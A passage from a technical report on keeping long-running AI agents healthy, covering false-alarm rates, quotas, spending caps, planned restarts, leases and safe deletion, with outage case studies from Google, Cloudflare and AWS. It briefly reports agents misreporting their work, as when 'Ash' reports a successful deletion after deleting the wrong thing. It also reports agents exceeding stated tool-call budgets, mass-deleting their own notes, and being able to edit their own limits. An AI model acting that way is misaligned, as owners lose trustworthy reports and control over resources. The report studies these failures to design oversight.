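Most agents are healthy on any given day, so even a fairly accurate check can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 agents are degrading. A check with 95% sensitivity detects about 9.5 of them. If it has a false-positive rate of 5%, it also flags 5% of the 990 healthy agents, or 49.5. Only 16% of the 59 alarms are then real. In general, with sensitivity s, false-positive rate f and a share p of agents degrading,

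Share of alarms that are real = sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

Better sensitivity would barely help here. Even 100% sensitivity would raise the share of alarms that are real only to 17%. Reducing the false-positive rate to 1% instead would raise it to 49%, and reducing it to 0.1% would raise it to 91%. False alarms also accumulate for the owner of a single agent. A daily check with a 5% false-positive rate has a 79% chance of raising at least one false alarm in 30 days, if the days are independent.

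Running a second check on the flagged agents often takes less work than perfecting the first. Suppose the owners of the 59 flagged agents run a memory probe with 90% sensitivity and a 2% false-positive rate. About 8.6 real alarms and one false alarm remain, so roughly 90% are real. RESIN similarly uses a low-overhead count to decide which servers to examine closely.

The calculation assumes that the two checks make independent errors. An upgrade that increases both memory and disk use could trigger false alarms from two resource checks at once, so it is better to combine a resource check with one that measures something else. The tolerable number of false alarms also depends on who receives them and how. An owner can tolerate more in a weekly report than in messages that wake somebody at night.

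The table matches each design to the forms of failure it can detect.

| Design | Growth toward a limit | Decay of stored content | Work without an owner | Work that quietly stops | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation threshold | Yes, for measured limits | No | Only if it uses a lot | No | Long use on servers |
| Forecast or trend test | Yes, if growth is fairly steady | No | Only if its use keeps growing | No | Server experiments, with many false alarms |
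| Comparison of many machines | Yes, for faults they share | No | Rarely | No | RESIN's production results |
| Absence alert | No | No | No | Yes, for registered jobs | Server failures it would have caught |
| Progress signal | Only once work slows | No | No | Yes | Reproduced server failures |
| Memory probe | No | Yes, for facts like the planted ones | No | No | Agent benchmarks |
| Tool probe | Only if the test reaches the limit | Expired logins | No | Yes, if a broken tool is the cause | Analogy with servers |
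| Comparison with system state | No | Yes, for facts a program can look up | Yes, with a register | Yes, with a register | Agent failures it would have caught |
| OpenTelemetry records | Context and token use | Reported changes to memory | No | Only with an absence alert | Product documentation |
| Operating-system tracing | Finds the source | No | Finds where it came from | No | Demonstrations on agents |

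## Quotas and budgets, and how they fail

A quota takes effect even when nobody is watching, whereas most monitoring only produces a warning that somebody has to read. If an owner limits an agent's transcripts to 2 GB of a 20 GB disk, the agent can reach that quota while most of the disk is still empty. The next attempt to save a transcript fails with an error about transcripts, and other programs can still write files. Without the quota, the first failure might come months later, in an unrelated program.

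A quota can also stop work that would have done no harm, so owners often set two limits. A soft limit sends a warning or slows the work down, while a hard limit refuses the request or ends the program.

Disk space and memory are stocks, so whatever an agent stores takes up space until something removes it. Tokens, calls and money are flows, so a cap on them applies to a period such as a day. *The Hidden Footprint* (Yu, Gui and colleagues, 2026) draws this distinction between the data an agent leaves on disk and the cost of running its model. An agent that reaches a daily token cap can work again the next day, whereas a full disk stays full. But an agent that spends its monthly budget by the 20th does nothing for the rest of the month, and its owner may not notice.

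Quotas can apply to one agent or to a whole fleet. Suppose ten agents share a 100 GB disk. Quotas of 10 GB each ensure that they all fit, but an agent that needs 12 GB fails even if the others use only 3 GB each. Quotas of 20 GB avoid this, but five agents that reach their quotas would fill the disk for all ten, so the owner also needs a limit or an alarm for the total. Likewise, a daily cap of $10 per agent lets 40 agents spend $400 a day, and an agent that creates helpers can raise the total further unless their spending counts toward its cap.

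### When a soft limit should warn

A soft limit should leave people enough time to respond before the hard limit. If L is the hard limit, r the growth per day and t the number of days people need, the warning level is

W = L − r × t

If a 20 GB disk gains 0.15 GB a day and its owner needs 14 days to respond, the warning should be sent when usage reaches W = 20 − 0.15 × 14 = 17.9 GB. The 14 days have to cover the time it takes somebody to read the warning, find the cause and free some space.

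The rule gives the owner less time than intended if growth speeds up. In the earlier example, daily growth starts at 0.15 GB and rises by 0.003 GB every day, so the disk reaches 17.9 GB after about 55 days and is full after 62. The owner gets six or seven days instead of 14. Recalculating W from recent growth reduces this error.

A sudden burst defeats the rule completely. If the disk holds 15 GB and the agent starts a 10 GB download, use passes the warning level and reaches the limit within minutes. Only a rate limit, which caps how quickly the agent can add data, can guarantee time to respond. If the agent may add a burst of b at any time plus c per day, the warning level becomes

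W = L − b − c × t

With b = 1 GB and c = 0.5 GB, the warning must come at 20 − 1 − 7 = 12 GB. The 10 GB download would then need the owner's approval. The guarantee also makes the warning come much earlier than is usually necessary. A disk that starts at 5 GB and grows by the usual 0.15 GB a day would reach 12 GB after 47 days, more than seven weeks before it filled.

### Limits on the machine

On Linux, an owner can put an agent's processes in a control group and limit the group's memory, processor time and number of processes. When memory use passes the soft limit, memory.high, the operating system slows the processes and tries to reclaim memory. When use reaches the hard limit, memory.max, and the system can't reclaim enough, it kills a process. The owner can also freeze the group, which pauses its processes without discarding what they hold in memory.

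Linux disk quotas combine a hard limit with a soft limit and a grace period. A user may exceed the soft limit until the grace period ends, after which the system refuses further writes. Quotas can also cap the number of files.

A bounded log deletes its oldest entries when it reaches a set size. This keeps the log from filling the disk but can delete the entries needed to diagnose a failure. A 10 MB log holds about 100,000 lines of 100 characters, so a script that logs the same error every second would push out the line that shows the cause in about 28 hours. Keeping the first few entries separately would avoid this.

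When a bounded queue is full, the program has to refuse new items, discard old ones or make the sender wait. Waiting loses nothing, but it made logins fail during the Kinesis outage. Discarding old items is better for usage statistics, while for unpaid invoices the program should refuse new items and report an error.

### How much agents use

Choosing a memory limit for an agent is hard because its memory use is low most of the time and occasionally very high. *AgentCgroup* measured Claude Code on 144 programming tasks. The harness used about 185 MB, and commands such as test runs raised the total to between 500 MB and 2 GB, usually for only a second or two. In the most extreme task, memory use averaged 264 MB and peaked at 4,060 MB, 15.4 times the average. A hard limit near the average would have killed this task, and one at the peak would have reserved memory it hardly ever used.

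*AgentCgroup* found that peak memory varied about twentyfold between tasks. In *AgentLens* (Hong, 2026), the task explained only 4% of the variation in peak memory, while the choice of framework (the software for building the agent) explained 53%. The results may differ because of how the studies were designed. *AgentCgroup* used one framework on many tasks, while Hong ran ten frameworks on the same 11 tasks, so differences between frameworks had more chance to show. An owner who changes the framework or the tasks should measure peak memory again.

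A limit on one resource is also a poor guide to limits on the others. Hong found almost no correlation between an agent's peak memory and the number of processes it started. The MetaGPT framework started an average of 117 programs per tool call, while the CAMEL framework started three. A process cap that suited CAMEL could stop MetaGPT during normal work.

These tasks typically lasted only 5 to 11 minutes in *AgentCgroup*. *DrSai* (2026) describes a physics agent that its developers monitored for about four hours. Its memory use rose from 412 MB to about 880 MB in the first three hours and then leveled off. A quota of 600 MB, chosen from the first readings, would have stopped a healthy agent. The developers saw no evidence of a leak, although four hours is too short to rule out a slow one. They projected less than 600 MB of new disk data a day. At 600 MB a day, 15 GB of free space would last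 25 days.

Disk use can grow faster than the amount of work. Yu and colleagues had agents read the same 2 KB status file repeatedly, and one configuration left 323 MB on disk after 200 rounds. Some frameworks save the whole conversation again at every step, so each copy is longer than the last. In the worst case, storage grew roughly as the number of rounds to the power 1.95, so doubling the rounds almost quadrupled the data. An owner who measured r during the first 50 rounds would set the warning level much too high.

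In another of their tests, six frameworks answered every question correctly. SmolAgents left nothing on disk, and the other five left between 0.32 MB (CrewAI) and 5.10 MB (LangGraph) per task. The extra data had some use, since a new process could resume work from LangGraph's files but not from CrewAI's. Yu and colleagues also measured a working system that prepares price quotes for a supply chain. Its median task left 715 KB, but one task in ten left 81 MB or more. Because growth can be this uneven, an owner needs weeks of readings to estimate r and should still expect jumps.

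### Slowing an agent instead of killing it

An agent that reaches a hard memory limit can lose more than the command that caused the problem. According to *AgentCgroup*, killing the agent's container destroys the context the agent has built up, and restarting is slow because setup took 31% to 48% of total task time. The restarted agent may also not reproduce its earlier work. Three runs of one task took 402, 222 and 259 seconds and produced three different solutions. A harness that saves its transcripts to disk, as OpenClaw does, would lose less.

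*AgentCgroup* therefore introduces a controller that slows or freezes low-priority work. It tests the controller by replaying the recorded memory use of three tasks at 50 times the original speed, with 1,100 MB available for a combined demand of about 1,233 MB. Without the controller, the system killed one task; with it, all three finished, and the high-priority task took only 2.8% longer. But a replay can't show how a live agent would react to a slow command. The agent might stop waiting and run the command again, adding to the load.

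The controller also puts each shell command in its own control group, so the system can stop a large test run without killing the agent. When a command is stopped this way, the controller adds a plain-language message to the command's error output that gives the peak memory use and suggests trying something smaller. Without this message, an agent might see only that the command failed and repeat it.

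### Caps on steps, tokens and money

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed reports of agents overspending, from open-source projects between 2023 and 2026. One user reported the largest loss, about $2,150. Another spent $235 in four days when Claude Code got stuck in a compaction loop. Khan searched for projects with such problems, so the collection shows that overspending recurs in many frameworks but not how common it is. Khan found no case where anyone prevented the overrun before a user paid for it, but a collection of overruns is unlikely to include one.

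Retry loops were the largest group in Khan's wider catalog of 110 reports and feature requests, with 27 entries. A cap on steps ends such a loop but doesn't limit its cost, because one step can cost far more than another. Khan ran a retry loop with a spending target of about half a cent, using frameworks that could limit only the number of steps or turns. In the worst case, spending reached 1,395% of the target. Similarly, a spending cap on each run doesn't limit the total across runs. With a cap of $0.50 per run, a scheduled job that starts every half hour can still spend $24 a day.

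Tools that counted money did better, but they checked the total only after each call, so one call could push spending over the cap before they refused the next. To prevent this, a program has to estimate a call's maximum cost, set that amount aside, and refuse the call if the budget can't cover it. Khan's software did this and stayed within the cap in every live test. So did a four-line Python counter when only one agent was spending.

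Such estimates have to be cautious, and Khan's default method set aside about four to six times the actual cost. The program returns the unused part after each call, but if it sets aside five times the cost, an agent making $0.50 calls still has to stop when less than $2.50 remains. The estimates can also be too low for reasoning models, because providers may charge for hidden reasoning that a cap on output length doesn't cover.

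Agents that share a budget can overspend it even if each one checks the balance first. Suppose $5 remains and two agents each plan a call that costs $4. If both read the balance before either call is recorded, both go ahead and together they spend $8. When Khan reproduced this race, the agents overspent in all 30 runs without a lock on the balance and in none of the 30 runs with one. Eleven entries in the catalog involve spending by agents that hand work to other agents.

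A cap on consecutive errors stops a loop sooner than a spending cap does, but repetition is a normal part of programming. In *AgentCgroup*, at least 85% of tasks included three or more consecutive runs of the same test command, and one series continued for 56 retries. A rule that stopped an agent at the third consecutive run would have interrupted most tasks. A better rule would count attempts that change nothing, such as test runs that fail in the same way with no code edits in between.

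### Telling an agent its budget

An owner can also tell the agent its budget and leave it to plan accordingly. This has not worked well as the only control. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) gave models an explicit limit on tool calls. Most of them made fewer calls as the price per call rose, but they systematically exceeded the limit.

Agents are also poor at predicting how much of a resource a task will need. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded five models working without a budget on puzzles, searches, code repairs and a simulated warehouse. They replayed each recording one turn at a time and asked the same model how much more it would need, or whether success was impossible. Every model underestimated more often than it overestimated in all four settings. On runs that eventually failed, the models still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time after 60% of the budget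 was gone. The team tested models from the spring of 2026, such as Claude Opus 4.7, and newer ones may do better.

Even these late predictions were useful. A harness that stopped each run when the model first declared it impossible would have saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs, depending on the model. The overall success rate would have fallen by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, because some of the stopped runs would have succeeded. This is a good trade for inexpensive routine tasks, though probably not for a nightly backup.

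Regular feedback might help agents plan. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) uses a prompt that reports the remaining tokens after every step and instructs the agent to decide how many the next step will use. Its budget counts only what the agent writes, but most of the cost of a long-running agent may come from what it reads, as with the idle heartbeat turns described earlier. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) studies only limits on tool calls and acknowledges that real agents have to manage several limits at once.

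### Google's login outage in 2020

A quota system can cause the failure it exists to prevent. On December 14, 2020, Gmail, YouTube and many other Google services failed for 47 minutes because Google could not verify that users were logged in. SecurityWeek's *Google Issues Post Mortem on Gmail, YouTube Outage* quotes Google's explanation that in October it had registered its User ID Service, which handles login credentials, with a new quota system. Parts of the old system remained in place and wrongly reported the service's usage as zero.

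A grace period delayed enforcement, so the false reading had no effect at first. When the period expired, the quota system automatically reduced the service's allowance. Google had safety checks against unintended quota changes, but they did not cover the case where a single service had a reported load of zero. The User ID Service rejects requests when it detects outdated data (SiliconANGLE, 2020). Soon after the cut, most of the data it read was outdated, and logins failed.

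Google restored service by turning off quota enforcement, so engineers didn't have to correct the false reading first. According to GitLab's *2020-12-14 Google services are intermittently available* (2020), an incident log from an affected customer, Google had identified the cause and a possible fix by 12:08 UTC. It disabled enforcement in one data center at 12:22 and in all of them at 12:27, and error rates were normal by 12:33.

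### Google Cloud's quota check in 2025

On June 12, 2025, a quota check at Google crashed before it could make any decision. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from a Google customer, reproduces the full incident report. Google had added the check on May 29 to Service Control, the Google Cloud program that checks whether each request is authorized and within quota, and released the code one region at a time. The release caused no trouble because the new code ran only for a certain kind of policy, and no such policy existed yet.

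At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on June 12, somebody added a quota policy with blank fields. Google copies these policies to every region within seconds. The new code could not handle the blank fields, so Service Control repeatedly crashed and restarted worldwide.

Engineers found the cause within ten minutes. The new check had an off switch, and they finished using it to disable the check everywhere about 40 minutes after the incident began. In some larger regions, so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded the database they all needed. The us-central-1 region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover fully. The outage also disabled Google's status page for about an hour, and some customers lost monitoring that ran on Google Cloud.

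### Cloudflare's file limit in 2025

On November 18, 2025, a fixed limit stopped much of the traffic through Cloudflare, whose network passes requests between many websites and their visitors. Cloudflare (2025) explains that its software scores how likely each request is to come from a bot, using traits, called features, that it reads from a file. To limit memory use, the scoring program accepted at most 200 features, and the file normally had about 60.

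The file came from a database query that did not specify which database to search. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed some access permissions, and the query began to return entries from a second database. The extra entries pushed the file past the limit of 200 features. In the newer version of Cloudflare's traffic software, the code that checked this limit was written as if the file could never exceed it, so the program crashed. Measurements by the network-monitoring company ThousandEyes were consistent with this account.

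The older version also handled the limit badly. It gave every request a bot score of zero without crashing or showing an error, so customers who blocked likely bots turned away many real visitors.

Cloudflare's engineers suspected an attack, partly because the failure came and went. The system produced a new file every five minutes, and at first only some parts of the database had the new permissions, so good and bad files alternated. By coincidence, Cloudflare's separately hosted status page also went down. The engineers stopped the bad files at 14:24 and replaced them with an earlier version. Most traffic had recovered by 14:30, three hours after the first errors.

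The five questions from accident theory have these answers:

| Question | Google, 2020 | Google Cloud, 2025 | Cloudflare, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did the condition enter? | In October, when the old system's false readings began to count | On May 29, with code that could not handle blank fields | When developers wrote code that crashed on an oversized file; no date is public |
| What margin hid it? | The grace period | No policy used the new code | About 140 unused places in the file |
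| What signal existed? | A reading of zero for a busy service | None in normal operation; a test with blank fields would have produced one | None until the file grew; then its number of features |
| Who could have seen it? | An engineer who compared the reading with actual logins | A reviewer or tester of the new code | An engineer who tested the program with too many features |
| What was the trigger? | The end of the grace period | A policy with blank fields; any similar policy would have done the same | A change in permissions; any other cause of an oversized file would have done the same |

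None of these failures involved a real shortage. Google's login service was not overusing resources, and Cloudflare's extra features were duplicates. These cases don't show that quotas do more harm than good, because companies rarely publish a postmortem when a quota works. All three come from large services, so they apply to agents only by analogy. But an agent's harness can just as easily misread a counter or crash on a blank setting.

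### What a safe limit needs

An owner should test what happens when an agent reaches a limit. The simplest way is to lower the limit on a copy of the agent until ordinary work exceeds it. The test should show whether the error message identifies the limit, whether the owner receives a warning, and whether the agent stops or keeps retrying. It should also confirm that the owner can still log in and free space. An 18 GB quota on a 20 GB disk leaves 2 GB for this.

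The owner also has to decide what happens if the check breaks. Google decided that Service Control should "fail open", letting requests through when a check fails. This suits a disk quota, since an hour without one seldom matters. It is riskier for a spending cap, because a retry loop could run up a large bill in that time. A compromise is to allow a small fixed amount of spending until the check works again. If a new settings file is invalid, the program can keep using the last valid one. Cloudflare's engineers restored service by putting the last valid file back by hand.

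A quota system should not act on an implausible reading. An agent that completed 48 heartbeat turns yesterday can't have used zero tokens, so a zero probably means the counter has stopped. The system should also check blank values, negative values and sudden large changes. A program that adjusts quotas automatically could limit each reduction to, say, 10% and ask a person to approve anything larger. During a grace period, it should report what it would do if enforcement were on. At Google, such a report could have shown weeks in advance that the login service would lose capacity.

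New limits and settings should reach a few agents before the rest. Google released its code gradually but sent the policy everywhere at once, as Cloudflare did with its feature file. A gradual release also has to exercise the new code. Trying a disk quota on one agent for a day doesn't show how the quota fails if that agent needs three months to reach it. A quick way to turn enforcement off is a useful backup, as both Google outages showed. When many agents restart after an outage, each should wait a random, increasing time between attempts so that they don't all call the same service at once.

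Finally, the agent must not be able to change its own limit. The agents that Shapira and colleagues studied could edit their own instruction files and run any command, so they could have changed or ignored a budget written in those files. An agent with administrator rights can also rewrite the settings of its control group. The limit should therefore be set somewhere the agent can't change it, such as on the host that runs its virtual machine or in the model provider's billing system. Khan points out that the agent's own code can't bypass a cap that the provider enforces. The agent can still ask for more resources. In *AgentCgroup*'s design, it may declare before a command that it expects to need a lot of memory, but a separate program sets the limit.

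## Restarting, expiring and cleaning up

A quota stops growth at a chosen level but removes nothing. To clear what has accumulated, an operator can restart the software from a clean state, give files and jobs an end date, or run a cleanup program that looks for things nobody needs. Each method sometimes removes something still in use.

### When a planned restart is worthwhile

Huang and colleagues, who proposed software rejuvenation in 1995, described an aging program as having four states. A freshly started program is robust and very unlikely to fail. Later it becomes failure-prone, for example because a leak has used up most of its spare memory. It then either fails and needs repair, or goes through a planned restart. Both return it to the robust state.

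Dohi, Goševa-Popstojanova and Trivedi, in *Analysis of Software Cost Models with Rejuvenation*, worked out the costs for a more general version of this model. Let h be the average time a program stays robust and f the average further time until it fails. A planned restart takes d₁ hours and costs c₁ per hour, while a failure takes d₂ hours to repair and costs c₂ per hour. If an operator restarts the program as soon as it becomes failure-prone, the average cost per hour is

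C(restart) = c₁d₁ / (h + d₁)

If the operator never restarts it, the average cost is

C(never) = c₂d₂ / (h + f + d₂)

Restarting a program as soon as it stops being robust is cheaper than never restarting it if the planned downtime costs less than the failures would. Suppose a program stays robust for 240 hours and, without a restart, fails 720 hours later. A restart takes 10 minutes and a repair takes 30. Over 1,000 hours, planned restarts cause about 0.69 hours of downtime and failures about 0.52, because restarts take a third as long but happen four times as often. But if an hour of planned downtime at 4 a.m. costs $100 and an hour of unexpected downtime costs $500, the restarts cost $69 and the failures $260. In this example, restarts are cheaper whenever an hour of unexpected downtime costs more than about 1.33 times as much as a planned one.

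Delaying a restart helps only in some cases. Dohi and colleagues proved that if a failure-prone program is equally likely to fail in every hour, the operator should restart it either immediately or never. If the risk keeps rising, as it might with a steady leak, it may be best to restart the program after a delay.

The calculation assumes that the operator can tell when the program becomes failure-prone. In practice this is often unclear, so operators restart programs on a timer or when some measurement gets worse.

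### Timers and measurements

The rates in the example come from *Proactive management of software aging*, in which Castelli, Harper and colleagues modeled both approaches for clusters of 2 to 16 servers. In a cluster, other servers take over the work of one that fails or restarts. When a cluster could do without only one server at a time, the best timer reduced downtime by about 25%, and a predictor that recognized 90% of failure-prone servers reduced it by about 60%. When the cluster could do without two, the timer reduced downtime by 95% to 98% and the predictor by 85%.

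With two spares, servers in the model could be restarted about every hour at little risk, so they spent very little time in the failure-prone state. The predictor had only one chance with each server, and a server it missed stayed in service until it failed. An agent on a single machine has no spare, so every unnecessary restart interrupts its work. This makes restarting based on measurements more attractive, provided the right thing is being measured.

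These results come from a model, not from working clusters, and the modeled predictor never raised a false alarm. But IBM sold a tool that forecast when a server would run out of a resource and could restart it in time. In one test, a large database under heavy load went from using 45% of its available memory to 100% in ten hours. The system then had to be rebooted and the database reconstructed, which a planned restart could have avoided. While building the tool, the team also found that some of the system calls it used to measure leaks had leaks themselves.

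*Cost-Effective Software Rejuvenation Combining Time-Based and Inspection-Based Policies* (Carnevali, Paolieri and colleagues, 2025) combines the two methods in a model of a program that controls a computer network. The first health test comes 93 minutes after a restart. A good result postpones the next test. A bad result may be a false alarm, so the test runs again at once, and the program restarts early only if the bad results continue. After a fixed number of tests, the program restarts at a set time regardless of the results. With four tests in each cycle, the program spent nearly half as much time in an undetected failure as with a timer alone, but had slightly more downtime overall.

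The timer's interval is hard to choose because the best value depends on how failure times are assumed to vary. In the same model, a common simplifying assumption gave a best interval of 600 minutes, while a more realistic assumption with the same averages gave 420 minutes.

### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

On February 25, 1991, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot missile battery protecting the area did not engage the Scud because its radar was searching in the wrong place. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an audit for a congressional subcommittee, traced the error to how long the battery's computer had been running.

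The computer counted the time since start-up in tenths of a second. To predict where a missile would appear next, it converted this count into seconds, but it could store the result with only 24 bits of precision. This caused a small error that grew in proportion to the running time.

| Hours since start-up | Timing error (seconds) | Shift in the search area (meters) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
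| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and reset its clock to zero. The designers had expected a battery to operate for only a few hours in one place before moving, but the one at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

On February 11, two weeks before the attack, the Army received Israeli data showing that the search area had shifted by 20% after eight hours. Army officials said that the Patriot could not track a Scud once the shift reached 50%. Since the shift grew steadily, it would reach that limit after 8 × 50 / 20 = 20 hours, but nobody did this calculation before the attack. The officials assumed that other crews were not running their systems for eight hours at a time.

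They corrected the software and released the new version on February 16. On February 21 they told crews that "very long run times" could shift the search area and that an improved version was coming. They did not say how long was too long. Wartime transport delayed the software, which reached Dhahran on February 26, the day after the attack.

Castelli and colleagues wrote that the deaths might have been prevented if the operators had followed advice to restart every eight hours. GAO mentions no such advice, and by its account the crews were given no specific interval. An instruction to restart at least every eight hours would have protected them until the software arrived. Likewise, an owner who knows that an agent's gateway leaks should write down an interval and schedule the restart, because the next person to read a note to restart it "regularly" won't know how often that is.

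A restart timer can protect against faults that nobody is measuring, such as the Patriot's clock error, but only if its interval is shorter than the time those faults take to cause harm.

### Leases and expiry dates

A lease is permission to hold a resource, and it expires unless somebody renews it. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposed them for computers that keep local copies of files from a shared server. A computer with a ten-second lease on a file can keep reading its copy without checking with the server whether the file has changed. During those ten seconds, the server must get the computer's approval before it lets anyone change the file. If the computer crashes or loses its connection, the server can wait for the lease to run out and then make the change, without finding out what went wrong.

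Short leases limit this wait but need more renewals. In a trace of real file use, a ten-second lease removed 90% of the messages that the computer would have needed to check with the server at every use. Total server traffic was only 4.5% higher than with leases that never expired, so longer leases could have reduced it only slightly. The holder must also stop using a lease slightly early, to allow for the time the grant took to arrive and for any difference between its clock and the server's.

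Expiry dates apply the same idea to scheduled jobs, credentials and files. A temporary file with an expiry date is deleted even if everyone forgets about it. Without a date, it stays until a cleanup program identifies it as unused, often on poor evidence. The program can check when somebody last opened the file, whether a process has it open now, and whether another file refers to it. But a spreadsheet that nobody has opened for 11 months may still be needed as the template for an annual tax return.

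Expiry also removes useful things that nobody remembered to renew. It therefore suits items that are easy to replace, such as downloaded software packages, but is dangerous for the only copy of a record.

The person or project that needs a job's result should be the one to renew its lease, so that the job ends when the project does. A job that renews its own lease at every run never expires, however useless it is. Ash's two endless scripts in *Agents of Chaos*, for example, could have renewed a lease every second.

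Credentials need to be renewed well before they expire. An expiry date limits how long a stolen key is useful, but if renewal breaks, as it did at Equifax, the credential stops working on that date. If a program tries to renew a 30-day key on day 15, there are two weeks left to fix a failed renewal.

### The DynamoDB outage

On October 19, 2025, a cleanup process at Amazon Web Services (AWS) deleted data that was in use and cut off access to DynamoDB, a database that many other Amazon services depend on. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia Region* (2025) explains how this happened. A program reaches DynamoDB by looking up the database's name in the domain name system (DNS), which returns a list of addresses for servers that can take the request. The available servers change constantly, so AWS updates the list automatically. One program, the Planner,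 regularly writes a new plan that lists the servers to use. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, independently put the plans into effect, so that if one fails, the others can continue.

The failure took five steps:

1. One Enactor picked up a plan and checked that it was newer than the plan then in use. It was. The Enactor began updating DynamoDB's various addresses but ran into unusually long delays and had to keep retrying.
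2. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans. A second Enactor took one of the newest and quickly applied it everywhere.
3. The second Enactor then started a cleanup, which deletes plans much older than the one just applied.
4. At the same moment, the slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main regional address and replaced the new plan with its old one. It had checked the plan's age only once, at the start, and that result was now out of date.
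5. The cleanup deleted the old plan because of its age, although it was now in use. This removed every server address from the main DNS entry.

The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state that prevented any Enactor from applying another plan, so the automation could not repair the damage. The outage began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. Engineers identified the DNS problem within 50 minutes and restored the entries by hand at 2:25 a.m.

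The Enactor checked a plan's age before applying it, but that check could be many minutes old by the time it made a change. The cleanup deleted only very old plans and assumed that they were unused. Each rule seems reasonable alone. Comparing the plans again at the moment of each change would probably have stopped the slow Enactor from applying its old plan. Even if the Enactor had applied it, the plan would have been protected if the cleanup had checked whether it was in use as part of the same indivisible operation that deleted it.

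EC2, Amazon's service for renting virtual machines, keeps a lease on each of its physical servers and renews it every few minutes through a check that needs DynamoDB. During the outage, DynamoDB was unreachable, so these leases gradually expired. Virtual machines already running stayed healthy, but EC2 could not start new ones on a server without a lease.

When DynamoDB came back, EC2's management software tried to renew all the leases at once. There were so many that the attempts timed out before they finished, and each one went back into the queue. AWS did not publish the numbers, but in an invented example, 9,000 servers need five-minute leases and the software can grant 20 a second. It has granted only 6,000 when the first ones start to expire, so it can never catch up, even without the extra load of retries.

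Engineers had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 a.m. they began limiting new requests and restarting some of the management machines, which emptied the queues. All servers had leases again by 5:28, but a backlog of network settings delayed full recovery until 1:50 p.m.

Expired credentials prolonged the outage for some customers of Redshift, Amazon's data warehouse. When a Redshift machine's credentials expire, automation replaces the machine. The automation could not start replacements while EC2 was failing, so the affected customers' data stayed unavailable, in some cases until 4:05 a.m. the next day. If the old machine can still do any work, an automatic repair should leave it running until its replacement is ready.

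AWS turned off the Planner and Enactor worldwide until it could fix the timing fault and add protection against wrong plans. It also planned to test EC2's recovery process, which its existing tests of large workloads had not covered well enough.

### What a restart does for an agent

The table shows what three kinds of restart clear, assuming a harness that, like OpenClaw, saves transcripts and scheduled jobs to disk.

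| What has accumulated | New session | Restart of the harness | Reboot of the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Cleared | Often reloaded from the transcript | Often reloaded from the transcript |
| Memory leaked by the harness | Stays | Cleared | Cleared |
| Background scripts | Keep running | May keep running | Stop, unless something starts them again |
| Memory files | Stay | Stay | Stay |
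| Scheduled jobs | Stay | Stay | Stay |
| Old files and transcripts | Stay | Stay | Mostly stay |

An owner who reboots the machine every night may therefore keep memory use low for months while the disk fills and the notes get worse. If the cause of a failure is on the disk, restarting can repeat the failure, as happened on the Spirit rover. Dohi and colleagues also doubted that repairing a failed program makes it as good as new, and their second model adds a cleaning restart after every repair. After a crash, an agent could likewise start a new session instead of reloading the old one, which may contain whatever led to the crash.

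When a new session starts, the agent loses any plan it has not written down. Claude Code had a similar problem when it cleared reasoning incorrectly. Huang and colleagues recommended restarting a server when it is least busy, but an agent that looks idle may be waiting for an approval halfway through a job. It is safer to restart between tasks, or after checking that a file records the current plan and the remaining work. A program should also save a list of running processes and their memory use before the restart, which erases the evidence of what was growing.

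### Deleting safely

Files, notes and jobs that survive a restart need some other form of cleanup, which the agent could do itself. It can tell from a note that a project has ended, which a rule based on age can't do. But it decides from its context and memory, which may no longer contain the reason for keeping something. One agent in AgingBench deleted nearly all of its notes in a single update. Ash also reported a successful deletion after deleting the wrong thing. An agent that alone decides what to delete can remove both a record and the note explaining why the record mattered.

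It is safer for the agent to propose deletions and give a reason for each. A separate program then checks that no process has the file open, that no scheduled job uses it, and that it is not on a list of protected items. The owner must approve the deletion of anything that nobody could recreate. This arrangement is based on an analogy with the server cases, and it would still fail to protect a file that only a person plans to use.

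Archiving makes mistakes reversible. The program moves a file out of the agent's reach and deletes it only after a waiting period, which should be longer than the longest gap between uses. If a monthly job uses the file, a 14-day wait could end before the next run, but a 35-day wait would cover a full cycle. With a 35-day wait, an agent that discards 0.1 GB a day would have 3.5 GB in the archive, so an archive on the same disk needs room for that. The equivalent for a scheduled job is to disable it for one full cycle and see whether anyone misses it. Archiving is the wrong choice for a leaked password or for personal data that someone has asked to have erased.

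In a trial run, the cleanup program lists what it would delete but deletes nothing. This can expose a badly written rule, such as one that selects every file when a folder name is blank. The list may be wrong by the time of the real run, because a file may come back into use in the meantime, as the old plan did at Amazon. The program therefore has to check each item again when it deletes it.

A cap on how much one run can remove limits the damage from errors that get past these checks. During the DynamoDB outage, health checks failed on working servers whose network settings had not yet arrived, and automation took those servers out of service. AWS then planned to limit how much capacity a load balancer, which spreads requests across servers, can remove when health checks fail. A similar rule for an agent's memory, blocking any update that deletes more than 10% of the notes, would have stopped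 the mass deletion in AgingBench.

Backups are the last protection, and they need to be tested, as GitLab's empty backup storage showed. An agent's owner can do this by restoring the memory files and scheduled jobs to a separate machine, asking questions with known answers, and comparing the jobs with the register of those that should exist. The restored copy must not have working email or active jobs, or it will start answering the same messages as the original. The agent should not have permission to delete the backups. The owner also needs to keep some backups for longer than a fault can go unnoticed. If a memory file was damaged six weeks before the owner noticed, and the oldest backup is 30 days old, every backup contains the damage.

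## Who should be responsible for watching agents

Every monitor, quota and cleanup rule needs somebody to set it up and act on its warnings. GitLab, for example, decided to make one person responsible after its backups failed unnoticed. An agent has more possible watchers than a backup job. They include the owner who launched it, a central team in the same company, the harness maker, the model provider, an outside evaluator and the agent itself.

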